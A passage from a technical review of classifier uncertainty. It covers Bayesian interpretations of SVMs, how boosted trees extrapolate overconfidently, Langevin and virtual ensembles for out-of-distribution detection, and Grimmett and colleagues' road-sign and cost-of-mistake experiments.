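| Hinge | None | 20% |
| One-third squared, two-thirds plain | Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 40% |
| Squared hinge | All | 100% |

Doing without the probabilities in the middle does not restore sparseness there, because any loss function that allows η to be estimated at 0.3 gives up sparseness over the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. *Sparse probabilistic classifiers* (2007) accepts this trade-off and adapts logistic regression to give proper probabilities only within an interval that the user chooses. It also warns that no theoretical argument supports the common practice of treating SVM scores as confidence.

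The theorem concerns data uncertainty where data is unlimited, so it doesn't directly apply at x = 100, but it weakens the case for trusting the sigmoid even near the training data. The problem is smaller in practice than in the limit, because with finite data the scores still vary with η. Grimmett and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which SVMs did well after calibration.

### The SVM as the most probable function

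An SVM user need not consider only one solution. *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Sollich, 2002) shows how to interpret the SVM's training objective using Bayes' rule. The term ½‖w‖² corresponds to a Gaussian process prior over score functions, with the SVM's kernel as its covariance. The hinge loss corresponds to a likelihood, with each example contributing a factor of exp(−C × loss). Minimising the sum of the two terms therefore finds the peak of the posterior, so the standard SVM solution is the single most probable function. The rest of the posterior contains the other plausible functions.

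This interpretation also helps in judging kernels, because one can check which functions the prior makes likely. For a polynomial kernel of degree ten, Sollich calculated that the typical size of the score differs by a factor of 243 between two opposite corners of a unit square. Few problems would justify assuming such a large difference, and the typical size keeps growing outside the square.

In a proper likelihood, the probabilities of the two labels must add up to 1, but with the hinge likelihood they do so only where the score is exactly 1 or −1. With C = 2, they add up to just 0.27 on the boundary. In an earlier version, Sollich assigned the missing probability to a "don't know" class. The 2002 paper instead rescales the whole model, which amounts to assuming that inputs are rarer where the score is close to zero. The probability of the "don't know" class depends only on the size of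 the score, so it would be the same for a distant input with a score of zero as for an ordinary input halfway between the classes.

After rescaling, the probability of B for scores between −1 and 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2Cf)). This is Platt's sigmoid with a = −2C and b = 0, so the values in the table above correspond to C = 1. But the SVM solution does not determine C. Doubling C from 1 to 2 and halving the kernel leaves the most probable function unchanged, so the boundary and scores stay the same. However, the probability of B at a score of 1 rises from 0.88 to 0.98, and the posterior around the peak changes shape. Sollich concludes that no property of the SVM solution alone, including its test error, can determine the class probabilities.

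This is probably the most precise support for the claim that one model leaves something out. Platt's method fits a slope to held-out labels, which measure how often the classifier is wrong near the data but not how widely the posterior extends elsewhere. Sollich would choose C by the evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over all the functions in the prior.

Sollich compared three ways of predicting class probabilities, using 50 artificial training examples with inputs between 0 and 1. The full average over the posterior gave the most cautious probabilities, as expected. Applying the sigmoid to the average score gave overconfident probabilities, a weakness shared by the Bayes point machine, which also averages scores. Applying the sigmoid to the plain SVM score came fairly close to the full average, because the SVM's scores were generally smaller than the average scores,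 which partly made up for ignoring the spread of scores. Sollich calls the result tentative because the data came from the model that the method assumes. The test inputs also lay in the same interval as the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods behave far from it.

MacKay's formula can be used to estimate the effect of averaging on distant inputs. If the squared-exponential SVM has a bias of 1, treated as known, the score of a plausible function far from the data varies around 1 with its full prior variance, which here is also 1. With a = −2, averaging lowers the probability of B from 0.88 to about 0.78 and raises the normalised entropy from 0.53 to 0.77. With a bias of zero, the probability is 0.5 with or without averaging.

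The standard SVM objective does not penalize the bias, which in Bayesian terms amounts to a flat prior on it. Sollich points out that with a kernel like the squared-exponential, such a prior gives all its weight to functions that assign every input to the same class. The suggested remedy is a prior of limited width, which would also bring the SVM's constant output far from the training data closer to 0.5.

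Kwok (1999), in *Moderating the Outputs of Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, had already applied MacKay's moderation to SVMs to reduce overconfidence and give rejection thresholds a clear meaning. With a linear kernel, however, moderation can still leave the probability high far from the training data. If the plausible slopes in the one-feature example had a standard deviation of 1 around their mean of 2, the score and its spread would both grow in proportion to distance. The probability would be 0.96 at x = 100 and stay there for inputs farther out.

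These methods require more computation than a standard SVM. Sollich expected that a separate sampling run for each prediction would usually take too much computation. Later Bayesian SVMs rewrite the hinge loss with a hidden variable for every training example, which allows faster approximations to the posterior. These methods don't contradict the original argument, because an SVM that averages over its posterior is no longer a single-boundary classifier. Grimmett and colleagues would count it among the methods they recommend.

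### Refitting the SVM on new samples

A simpler way to get several boundaries is to train the SVM several times. Gruber and Buettner (2023) did this in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, for SVMs and seven other kinds of classifier on artificial problems with two features. They drew 64 training sets of 300 points from the same distribution and fitted each classifier to every set. The SVMs used a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5.

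To measure how much the refitted models disagree about an input, they used a quantity called Bregman information. With two classes it is

average of ln(1 + exp(f)) − ln(1 + exp(average of f))

This value is 0.64 for the earlier pair of models with scores of 9 and −1, and zero for two models that both give 4. It stays close to zero when the scores differ but the probabilities hardly do. Scores of 10 and 12, for example, give about 0.00001.

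Refits of nearest-neighbour and tree-based classifiers disagreed along a narrow line at the decision boundary, even in places without data. For the neural network, disagreement along the boundary grew with distance from the data. Refits of SVMs and Gaussian processes disagreed only near the training distribution. Gruber and Buettner conclude that these two methods "can indicate where the training distribution ends", and suggest them as possible out-of-distribution detectors for low-dimensional data.

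This pattern is nearly the reverse of what the argument from robotics requires, which is for the predictions of plausible models to differ more with distance from the training data. Far from the data, the output of each refitted SVM approaches its own constant, and these constants are similar because the 64 samples come from one distribution. Refitted Gaussian processes also give similar predictions there for the same reason, even though the variance within each one is largest there.

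Refitting an SVM shows how the selected function changes with the sample. The Gaussian process posterior contains every function that fits, including many that no training run would select, and with a squared-exponential kernel these differ most far from the data. Refitted SVMs disagree little both far from the data and deep inside a class, so low disagreement alone can't distinguish the two cases. A detector based on disagreement would also need the SVM's score, which is large in magnitude inside a class and close to the constant bias term far from the data.

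Refitting should work better for linear SVMs, because lines fitted to different samples tilt differently and so spread apart farther from the data. The method still needs fresh training sets, and only a simulation can supply an unlimited number of them. With real data, one would have to resample the single set available. Gruber and Buettner checked resampling only for a neural network.

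## Boosted trees, and ensembles of boosted trees

Training a boosted classifier keeps only one model, a weighted sum of hundreds of decision trees. The individual trees are not plausible models on their own. For example, suppose the A examples lie at 0.5 and 4.5 and the B examples at 2.5, with the same number at each point, and each tree is a stump, a tree with a single split. No stump labels all three groups correctly, but a weighted sum of three stumps does.

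AdaBoost, the best-known early boosting algorithm, starts with equal weights on all training examples. In each round it selects the stump with the lowest weighted error e and gives it a coefficient of ln((1 − e)/e). It then multiplies the weight of every mislabelled example by (1 − e)/e, so those examples count more when it selects the next stump. The predicted class is the sign of the weighted sum of the stumps' outputs. With ties broken arbitrarily, AdaBoost needs three rounds for the three groups.

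| Stump | Weighted error | Coefficient | Output at 0.5 | Output at 2.5 | Output at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.69 | A | B | B |
| B below 3.5 | 1/4 | 1.10 | B | B | A |
| A everywhere | 1/6 | 1.61 | A | A | A |
| Weighted sum | | | −1.20 (A) | 0.18 (B) | −2.01 (A) |

The second stump outputs B at 0.5, where every training example is an A, because it is correcting the first stump's mistake at 4.5. The third stump then corrects the second one's mistake at 0.5. The second stump's B therefore doesn't mean that the label at 0.5 is in doubt. Each stump alone mislabels a third of the training data, so none is a plausible model. Only their sum fits the data, and it is one function with one score. A random forest differs because training builds each of its trees independently.

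Gradient boosting extends the idea to other loss functions. Each round has the form

fₜ(x) = fₜ₋₁(x) + r hₜ(x)

where r is the learning rate and hₜ is a new small tree. The tree approximates the negative gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which each training example's score should move to reduce the loss fastest. LogitBoost, which Grimmett and colleagues trained with 500 small learners, uses the logistic loss and takes Newton steps, which also allow for the curvature of the loss. It turns the final score into a probability with

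p(B | x) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + exp(−f)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2f))

This is Platt's sigmoid with a = −2 and b = 0. Grimmett and his co-authors expected LogitBoost to have the same problem as the SVM because it "ultimately settles on a single decision boundary across the input space". Whether LogitBoost is overconfident far from the data also depends on how large its scores become and what happens to them outside the training range.

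### Why the scores keep growing

The logistic loss for a score f is ln(1 + exp(−2yf)), where the label y is +1 for B and −1 for A. This loss is above zero at every finite score, unlike an SVM's hinge loss, which is zero once yf reaches 1. If the trees can separate the classes, training can therefore always reduce the logistic loss by increasing the magnitude of the scores.

The original one-feature data, with A between 0 and 1 and B between 2 and 3, are separable in this way. For a B example with score f, the negative gradient is 2/(1 + exp(2f)), which is always positive. If every tree splits at 1.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the score of the B examples grows as follows.

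| Number of trees | Score f | p(B) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 0.974 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 0.9975 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 4.15 | 0.99975 | 0.003 |

From 100 trees onwards, fitting ten times as many trees to the same data makes the probability of A about ten times smaller. The score grows faster with Newton steps: without a learning rate to shrink them, LogitBoost's score would pass 3 after five rounds and reach about 250 after 500. Cross-validation would not stop this growth, because the held-out examples also fall on the correct side of 1.5, so more trees reduce their loss as well.

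Overlapping classes limit the scores. In a leaf (one of the regions a tree divides the feature space into) where 90% of the examples are Bs, the loss is lowest at a score of 1.1, which gives a probability of 0.9. Deeper trees can weaken this limit by isolating small groups of examples that happen to share a label. In *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026), boosted models had a median confidence between 0.97 and 1.00. The random forest in the same comparison had the highest accuracy, 0.889, but a median confidence of about 0.75. The paper attributes the boosted models' confidence to sequential error correction, which makes probabilities more extreme.

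### The outermost leaves have no outer edge

The thresholds in a tree lie within the range of the training data, so the outermost leaves extend to infinity. In the one-feature example, the leaf "above 1.5" contains both x = 3 and x = 100. After 1,000 trees, the query at x = 100 has a score of 2.99 and a probability of 0.9975, the same as the B examples. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that combining many trees does not help because each tree is constant within each leaf, so their sum is also constant beyond the last split.

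For distant inputs, boosted trees repeat their prediction from the nearest edge of the training data. By contrast, an SVM with a linear kernel becomes more confident with distance, and one with a squared-exponential kernel makes the same prediction for every distant input. Boosted trees are overconfident at x = 100 because training made them confident about the B examples, and the outermost leaf applies the same prediction to every input farther out. If the labels near x = 3 were evenly mixed, the probability at x = 100 would be close to 0.5.

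The same flat extrapolation occurs in regression, where the target is a number and the effect is easy to measure. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) includes a test in which models trained on buildings with at most 25% glazing predicted the heating load of buildings with 40%. Heating load rises with glazing, but the trees' predictions and uncertainty intervals stayed where they had been at the edge of the training data. The intervals from two boosted methods, NGBoost and a version of LightGBM that predicts quantiles, contained the true value for only 2% of the test buildings. Conformal calibration, which adjusts intervals using errors on held-out data, raised coverage to no more than 4%, because the held-out buildings came from the range where the intervals had been right. On another dataset, a Gaussian process's intervals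 covered every test point but were useless because they were twice as wide as the target's whole range.

NGBoost was designed to report uncertainty, but it fails to do so on inputs far from its training data. For each input it predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and it is trained to make the observed targets likely under that distribution. Malinin and colleagues point out that this captures only data uncertainty. The trees learn the standard deviation from the scatter of the targets in each region. If the targets near x = 3 have a standard deviation of 0.5, NGBoost predicts 0.5 at x = 100 as well. A larger value there would not change the training loss, since no training example lies nearby.

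### Confidence Boosting

Some of the researchers who proposed introspection tried to improve boosting's uncertainty estimates without averaging over models. In *Confidence Boosting*, Triebel, Grimmett and Posner (2013) used the fact that AdaBoost works with any stump whose weighted error is below one half. In each round, their method, ConfidenceBoost, selects the stump whose uncertainty best matches its mistakes, rather than the most accurate one. The training error therefore falls more slowly, and the classifier needs more stumps.

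A stump outputs only a label, so the researchers needed a way to measure its uncertainty. They put the distance between the feature value and the threshold through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and then calculated the normalised entropy. To compare uncertainty with mistakes, they considered the point-biserial correlation coefficient, a standard measure of how a yes-or-no variable relates to a continuous one:

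r = ((μ₁ − μ₂) / σ) √(n₁n₂ / n²)

Here μ₁ is the mean uncertainty of the n₁ examples the classifier mislabelled, μ₂ is the mean for the n₂ it labelled correctly, and σ is the standard deviation of the uncertainty over all n examples. A positive r means that mistakes tend to be more uncertain than correct answers. If a classifier makes no mistakes, n₁ is zero and so is r, even when the classifier is certain of all its answers. The researchers thought this undervalued such classifiers, and left out the square root in their experiments.

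But the shortened formula also fails when a classifier makes no mistakes, because μ₁ is then an average over no examples. This happened in the first experiment, where five of the six classifiers made no mistakes on the test set when distinguishing stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries. Two Gaussian process classifiers nevertheless received values of −0.72 and −0.86, two SVMs −0.96 and −1.27, and LogitBoost −196,189.581.

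The values would be negative if the software treated the missing average as zero, because the measure would then be −μ₂/σ, which contains no information about mistakes. LogitBoost's value would mean only that σ was tiny because its uncertainties were nearly identical on all the test signs. ConfidenceBoost scored 9.113, but its recall of 0.995 and accuracy of 0.997 are consistent with a single mistake among 400 signs. With the square root restored, its value would be about 0.46. Neither LogitBoost's result nor ConfidenceBoost's is good evidence about how introspective the classifiers were.

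In the second experiment, Triebel and colleagues trained standard AdaBoost and ConfidenceBoost on two kinds of road sign and tested them on a third. ConfidenceBoost was more uncertain, as intended, but standard AdaBoost was also fairly uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that boosting labels unseen classes with very high certainty. The researchers call their findings preliminary and offer no theoretical justification.

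ConfidenceBoost also can't solve the problem at x = 100, because it still adds up stumps whose outer sides extend to infinity. When it selects stumps, it even treats inputs farther from the threshold as more certain.

### Sampling whole boosted models

Malinin and colleagues trained several complete boosted models and measured how much their predictions differed. Unlike a single tree inside a boosted model, each of these models fits the data by itself, so it can count as a plausible model.

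Stochastic gradient boosting fits each new tree to a random subset of the training data, so repeating the training with different random seeds gives different models. These models are not guaranteed to represent the posterior.

Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting has such a guarantee, at least in the limit of many rounds. It changes ordinary gradient boosting in two ways. Before fitting a tree, it adds Gaussian noise with variance 2/(βr) to the gradients, where r is the learning rate and β controls the amount of noise. It also shrinks the existing model by a factor of 1 − γr before adding the tree, where γ is a small constant. The noise keeps the model moving among different solutions, and the shrinkage keeps its scores from growing without limit. After enough rounds, the probability of finding the model with leaf values θ is proportional to

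exp(−β L(θ) − βγ ‖Γθ‖²)

where L is the average loss on the N training examples and Γ is a matrix that depends on how the algorithm builds trees. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, then N times L is −ln p(D | θ). Setting β = N and γ = 1/(2N) therefore gives

exp(ln p(D | θ) − ½‖Γθ‖²)

This is the likelihood multiplied by a Gaussian prior on the leaf values, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule except for a constant.

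The shrinkage stops the scores from growing, but only at high confidence. In the one-feature example with 1,000 training examples, ignoring the noise, the shrinkage balances the gradient at a score of about 3.5, where the probability is 0.999.

Correct sampling doesn't make the plausible models disagree more as inputs get farther from the training data either. Each sampled model is constant beyond its last split, so its score, and therefore the spread across models, is the same at x = 100 as at x = 3. The first premise of the argument from robotics therefore fails for this family of models when there is only one feature. With several features, an input can also be unfamiliar because it combines feature values that never occur together in the training data, and the sampled models can disagree on such inputs.

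### The heart and the spiral

Malinin and his co-authors tested this on an artificial dataset with two categorical features, each with nine values, which gives a grid of 81 cells. The target in each cell was a random value plus noise. They left a heart-shaped group of cells empty and generated 1,000 training examples for each of the others. They then trained ten Langevin models with 1,000 trees each.

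The training data contained every value of each of the two features but none of the combinations inside the heart, so it didn't constrain the predictions there. The ensemble's total uncertainty was correct in the cells with data but arbitrary inside the heart. The spread alone separated the empty cells from the others perfectly.

A second dataset, with three classes arranged in a spiral, was harder because its features were continuous. The researchers added rotated coordinates and the distance from the centre as extra features to make the task easier for trees. The models' behaviour at the edge of the data continued outwards, as expected, because the trees' outermost leaves extend beyond the data. The ensemble's total uncertainty was high along the class boundaries and in some sectors outside the data. The spread distinguished the unfamiliar regions from the class boundaries, but still showed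 traces of the boundaries.

This is probably because different models put their thresholds in slightly different places. In the one-feature example, one model might split at 1.45 and another at 1.55. They would then disagree at x = 1.5 but give the same label at x = 100. A high spread can therefore come from small shifts in a boundary near familiar data as well as from a lack of data.

On both artificial datasets, the spread was much smaller than the data uncertainty and added very little to the total. The spread can still be useful. Suppose all ten models give class B a probability of 0.7 for a familiar but noisy input. For an OOD input, five give 0.99 and five give 0.90.

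| Input | Averaged p(B) | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but noisy | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 |
| OOD | 0.945 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Total entropy ranks the OOD input as the less uncertain of the two. Mutual information ranks them correctly, but its value is only 0.03.

### Virtual ensembles

Ten models take ten times as much computation and memory as one. Malinin and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute, the virtual ensemble, which uses a single Langevin model. Its members are partial sums of the model's trees, such as the sum of the first 550, each of which is a complete classifier. Individual trees can't serve as members, for the reason given at the start.

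The ensemble consisted of every 50th partial sum from the second half of training a single 1,000-tree model. Skipping the first half gives the process time to approach the posterior, and leaving gaps of 50 trees makes the members less alike. Predicting with the full model already requires adding up all the trees, so the ensemble takes no longer to compute than one model. The program only has to store the intermediate totals and rescale them to undo the later shrinkage.

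The procedure works on any boosted model, but its justification depends on the Langevin noise. Without the noise, the B examples in the one-feature case would score 2.64 after 500 trees and 2.99 after 1,000, only because training had run longer. Even with the noise, the members share at least their first 500 trees, so they vary much less than independent models.

On the heart dataset, the virtual ensemble still detected the empty cells perfectly, although its spread was much smaller. On the spiral, it struggled to distinguish unfamiliar regions from class boundaries. The researchers argue that a virtual ensemble behaves like a true one when there are many trees and the gaps are large. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) objects that the method has no formal guarantees.

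### Detecting inputs from other datasets

Malinin and his co-authors ran their real-data tests on eight classification and ten regression datasets. They used each dataset's ordinary test set as the familiar inputs. Real OOD examples were hard to find, so they took inputs from another dataset, usually one about songs, and scaled the numerical features with the familiar data's means and variances. They filled in categorical features at random from the known categories. Each true ensemble had ten models of 1,000 trees.

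The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the classification datasets. The single models and true ensembles use stochastic gradient boosting, and each virtual ensemble comes from a single Langevin model. The first two columns of results use the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the last two use mutual information.

| Dataset | Single model, entropy | Ensemble, total entropy | Ensemble, spread | Virtual ensemble, spread |
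|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 53 | 52 | 89 | 85 |
| Amazon | 86 | 86 | 88 | 67 |
| Click | 61 | 64 | 91 | 90 |
| Internet | 67 | 70 | 87 | 81 |
| KDD-Appetency | 29 | 47 | 90 | 93 |
| KDD-Churn | 81 | 82 | 99 | 92 |
| KDD-Upselling | 53 | 62 | 97 | 78 |
| Kick | 45 | 52 | 98 | 89 |

The single-model results support the claim that one boosted classifier can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. On Adult, the model's entropy detected unfamiliar inputs little better than guessing. On Kick and KDD-Appetency, the AUROC was below 50%, so the model tended to be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

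The second column of results counts against the fourth premise, that averaging the predicted probabilities restores the missing uncertainty. Averaging ten models changed the AUROC from 53% to 52% on Adult and from 45% to 52% on Kick. The large improvement came from measuring the spread separately. A robot that relied only on the averaged probabilities would have gained almost nothing on these two datasets.

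The Amazon dataset is the exception to the pattern. The single model reached 86%, and the spread of the ordinary ensemble raised this only to 88%. The spread of a true Langevin ensemble reached 74%, and that of the virtual ensemble 67%. Sampling from the posterior therefore had no practical advantage over using random subsets of the data here. On most of the other datasets, the two kinds of true ensemble did about equally well.

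The virtual ensembles were much weaker on regression, where uncertainty means the variance of the prediction. On a dataset of building energy use, the AUROC was 67% for a single model, 100% for the spread of the ensemble and 32% for the spread of the virtual ensemble. The virtual ensemble did worse than the single model on seven of the ten regression datasets. Malinin and his co-authors suspect that categorical features, which were present in the classification data, make the partial sums more diverse. Even the true ensembles sometimes failed, as on the regression dataset Kin8nm, where every method scored between 42% and 45%.

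Ensembles didn't improve the detection of ordinary mistakes on the familiar test sets, as measured by the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio is 100 when a classifier's uncertainty ranks all its mistakes above its correct answers, and 0 when the ranking is random. On Adult, it was 72 for both the single model and the ensemble's total uncertainty, but 49 for the spread among the ensemble's members. On Kick, the values were 44, 44 and 34. Most mistakes on familiar data presumably come from noise and overlapping classes, which a single model can already represent. Introspection in the full sense requires high uncertainty for mistakes on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so one uncertainty score may not be enough.

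The design also limits how far these results apply to deployment. Inputs from an unrelated dataset with randomly chosen categories differ from the training data in many features at once. A classifier used in a car or a hospital is more likely to encounter inputs that are unusual in only a few features.

### When data uncertainty is the better signal

Later experiments show that the spread is not always the best detector for boosted trees. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), Haas and Hüllermeier trained ensembles of ten LightGBM models on 23 datasets whose classes have a natural order, such as wine quality. They created OOD inputs the same way Malinin and his co-authors did. The table shows some of their AUROC percentages for the entropy-based measures.

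| Dataset | Data uncertainty | Spread | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 87 | 38 | 85 |
| TAE | 83 | 64 | 85 |
| White Wine | 71 | 99 | 85 |
| ERA | 22 | 99 | 26 |

The spread did better than data uncertainty on 17 of the 23 datasets and worse on the other six. On the breast cancer data, a detector based on the spread would have done worse than guessing, while one based on data uncertainty would have worked well. The reverse was true on ERA.

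Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that OOD inputs often land in leaves that contain a mix of classes. Every model then splits its probability between classes in a similar way, so data uncertainty is high but the spread between models is low. By contrast, ensembles of small neural networks made confident predictions outside the training data, and for them spread was clearly a better signal than data uncertainty.

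Mixed leaves may be especially common in small datasets. The breast cancer data have only 194 examples, and LightGBM's default settings, which the researchers kept, require at least 20 examples in each leaf. The other five datasets where the spread did worse are also small, with 74 to 625 examples. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the spread did better on several datasets of similar size.

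### Changing the leaves, and what libraries offer

If constant leaves are the problem, one solution is to replace them. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (Cinquin, Rukat and colleagues, 2023) uses soft trees, which send an input to every leaf with different weights instead of to just one. Some of the trees also have linear leaves, whose predictions can continue to rise or fall outside the training range. The paper then approximates the posterior over the trees' parameters.

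When Cinquin and colleagues plotted functions sampled from this posterior, they agreed within the training data and spread apart outside it. The argument from robotics relies on this pattern, which here comes from a change in the model family. Functions from Langevin boosting, which had constant leaves, varied less outside the data. Compared with a Langevin ensemble, boosted soft trees with linear leaves raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 87% to 95% on a protein dataset but lowered it from 70% to 60% on the song data. The soft trees were also slower to train on small datasets and were tested only on regression.

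*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) puts a Gaussian process in each leaf of a single tree. A gate activates the process when an input lies outside the range of the leaf's training examples. The paper reports substantial gains on regression tasks that required extrapolation. The gate compares the input directly with the training data, which an ordinary boosted model does not do.

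Current software makes it fairly easy to build ensembles of standard trees. The open-source library CatBoost includes Langevin boosting and virtual ensembles. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses CatBoost's posterior-sampling mode, which combines Langevin boosting with random weights on the training examples. It also tests a bagged version of NGBoost, which trains several models on different samples of the data. The variance of their predicted means provides a measure of knowledge uncertainty, which a single NGBoost model does not provide. With XGBoost and LightGBM, users can train several models on random subsets of the data and compare their predictions, as Haas and Hüllermeier did.

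*Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* defines uncertainty differently, as how much the predictions would change if someone collected a new dataset and retrained the model. This is close to the refitting experiment with SVMs and has the same limitation far from the data. Retrained trees would again repeat the values at the edge of their training range, and those values would differ little from one retraining to the next if the edge contained plenty of data.

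CatBoost can also draw approximate samples from a Gaussian process, but the kernel comes from trees, so this does not reproduce the return to 0.5 in the earlier Gaussian process example. If the kernel is based on how often two inputs share a leaf, the scores at x = 3 and x = 100 are perfectly correlated, because no tree separates the two inputs. The classifier is then exactly as uncertain at x = 100 as at x = 3.

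## The road-sign and driving experiments, and their correction

The fifth premise of the argument from robotics, that averaging over models leads to better decisions, needs experimental evidence. Grimmett and colleagues first tested whether classifiers that average over models are more uncertain about objects from unseen classes, and then whether this uncertainty prevents serious mistakes. They calculated which action each predicted probability would have led to, and the resulting penalty, without driving a robot.

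The experiments compared seven classifiers. LogitBoost and two SVMs, one with a linear kernel and one with a squared-exponential kernel, each have a single decision boundary. Two Gaussian process classifiers with the same two kernels average over functions, as does the informative vector machine (IVM). The IVM is a faster approximation to a Gaussian process that uses only the most informative training examples, here 40% of them. The seventh classifier was a random forest.

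### Two familiar road signs and five new ones

The first experiment used a public collection of more than 50,000 photographs of German road signs. Seven classifiers learned to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, using 200 images of each sign. The features were 200 numbers per image, each measuring how well a small patch from a randomly assembled dictionary matched one part of the image. On 400 held-out images of the same two signs, all the classifiers had perfect precision and recall, so these standard measures could not be used to choose between them.

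The researchers then showed the classifiers five signs that were not in the training set: roadworks, keep left, right ahead, yield and a speed limit of 70 kph. The only labels were "stop" and "lorries prohibited", so either answer was wrong, and the ideal response was a normalised entropy close to 1. For each sign, they repeated the training and testing 40 times with new patches and images.

An earlier version of the experiment, in the 2013 conference paper, used ten repetitions and five of the seven classifiers. The table gives the mean normalised entropy on the unseen signs. The averages weight the five signs equally.

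| Classifier | Lowest sign, 2016 | Highest sign, 2016 | Average, 2016 | Average, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SVM, linear | 0.177 | 0.705 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| SVM, squared-exponential | 0.407 | 0.641 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Random forest | 0.394 | 0.904 | 0.69 | – |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential | 0.546 | 0.934 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| IVM | 0.539 | 0.931 | 0.72 | – |
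| Gaussian process, linear | 0.569 | 0.925 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

With two classes, an entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of about 99.8%, 0.51 to about 89%, and 0.72 to about 80%. On average, the Gaussian processes were more uncertain than the SVMs with the same kernel in both versions of the experiment. This supports the claim that averaging adds uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

However, the difference in confidence between LogitBoost and the SVMs is about twice as large as the difference between the SVMs and the Gaussian processes. LogitBoost and the SVMs all have a single boundary, so the number of boundaries can't explain the larger difference. A more likely explanation is that Platt's method calibrates the SVMs' scores on held-out examples, while LogitBoost's scores grow steadily and are not calibrated.

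On one sign, the random forest was no more uncertain than the squared-exponential SVM, with a mean entropy of 0.394 against 0.407. Most of the classifiers were more confident about this sign than about any other, which matches what Grimmett and colleagues report about the 70 kph sign. They suggest that the 70 kph sign resembles one of the training classes, the sign that prohibits lorries, which is also a white disc with a red rim. If so, the new sign probably lies close to the training data, where the models being averaged disagree little and averaging therefore adds little uncertainty.

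Some of the other differences are also uncertain. On one sign, the squared-exponential Gaussian process had a mean entropy of 0.577 and the SVM had 0.488. The gap of 0.089 is smaller than the standard error reported for either value.

The 2013 results also show how much the kernel can matter. The Gaussian process with a linear kernel was less uncertain than the squared-exponential SVM on three of the five signs, even though it averaged and the SVM didn't. On the sign with the lowest entropies, the squared-exponential Gaussian process and the SVM were nearly tied, at 0.259 and 0.255. The 2013 classifiers were trained on 400 images of each sign, twice as many as in 2016, which may be one reason nearly all of them were more confident.

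The squared-exponential SVM behaved much as its formula predicts for distant inputs. In 2013, its mean entropy was between 0.306 and 0.335 on four of the five signs, and for some signs the entropy hardly varied between images. The researchers attributed this narrow distribution to how slowly the estimated probabilities change far from the decision boundary. An SVM that gives every unfamiliar sign a confidence of about 94% is overconfident, but its output might still help detect unfamiliar signs if familiar ones reliably get 99%. The experiments don't show whether it does, because the researchers compared mean entropies and histograms and did not report an AUROC for separating unfamiliar signs from familiar ones.

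### The price of a missed obstacle

In the second experiment, the classifiers had to detect one kind of object against a varied background. The researchers used three public datasets of traffic lights filmed from a car in Paris, pedestrians, and cars photographed in a German city. They again designed the features by hand, using patch templates for the traffic lights and histograms of edge directions in small cells of the image for the other two.

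| Dataset | Training objects | Training backgrounds | Test objects | Test backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Pedestrians | 250 | 500 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Cars | 200 | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

Grimmett and colleagues deliberately kept the training sets small because catastrophic mistakes are rare, and larger sets would have made them too rare to study in tests of this size. They argue that a robot operating for years will still make such mistakes.

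By conventional measures, the SVMs and Gaussian processes were almost equally good. On pedestrians, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.912 for the squared-exponential SVM and 0.913 for the Gaussian process with the same kernel. LogitBoost scored 0.869, and the random forest scored 0.744 because it gave 40% of the pedestrians a probability below 0.5.

The researchers then let the probabilities choose between two actions, stop and go. The rule is the one from the earlier example of the self-driving car, with a cost of C instead of 1,000 for a collision and still 1 for a needless stop. If p is the predicted probability of an obstacle, the robot should go only if C × p < 1 − p, which means

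p < 1 / (1 + C)

Raising C from 1 to 10 million makes the robot more and more cautious.

| Cost of a miss, C | The robot goes only if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000001 |

When C = 10,000, the threshold is 1/10,001. If a classifier gives a patch a probability of 0.001 of containing a traffic light, the expected loss is 10 for going and 0.999 for stopping, so the robot stops. At a probability of 0.00001, the expected loss is 0.1 for going and nearly 1 for stopping, so the robot goes. If that patch does contain a traffic light, the loss is 10,000, which is four times the total loss from stopping needlessly for all 2,500 background patches in the test. A classifier that makes a single mistake of this kind therefore does worse than a rule that always stops.

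In automatic emergency braking, which Grimmett and colleagues mention, an unnecessary emergency stop is instead worse than a missed chance to brake. If it is ten times as bad, then by the same calculation the car should brake only when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The dangerous mistakes are then overconfident detections, with probabilities near 1.

At high values of C, the experiment depends on very small probabilities. A training set of 750 patches is too small to determine whether an object is present in one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 patches of a certain kind. At such low values, the predicted probability depends mostly on the shape of the sigmoid and the assumptions built into the model. The random forest is a special case because its 500 trees vote, so its smallest probability above zero is 0.002. Once C reaches 499, a robot using the forest goes only if no tree votes for an obstacle.

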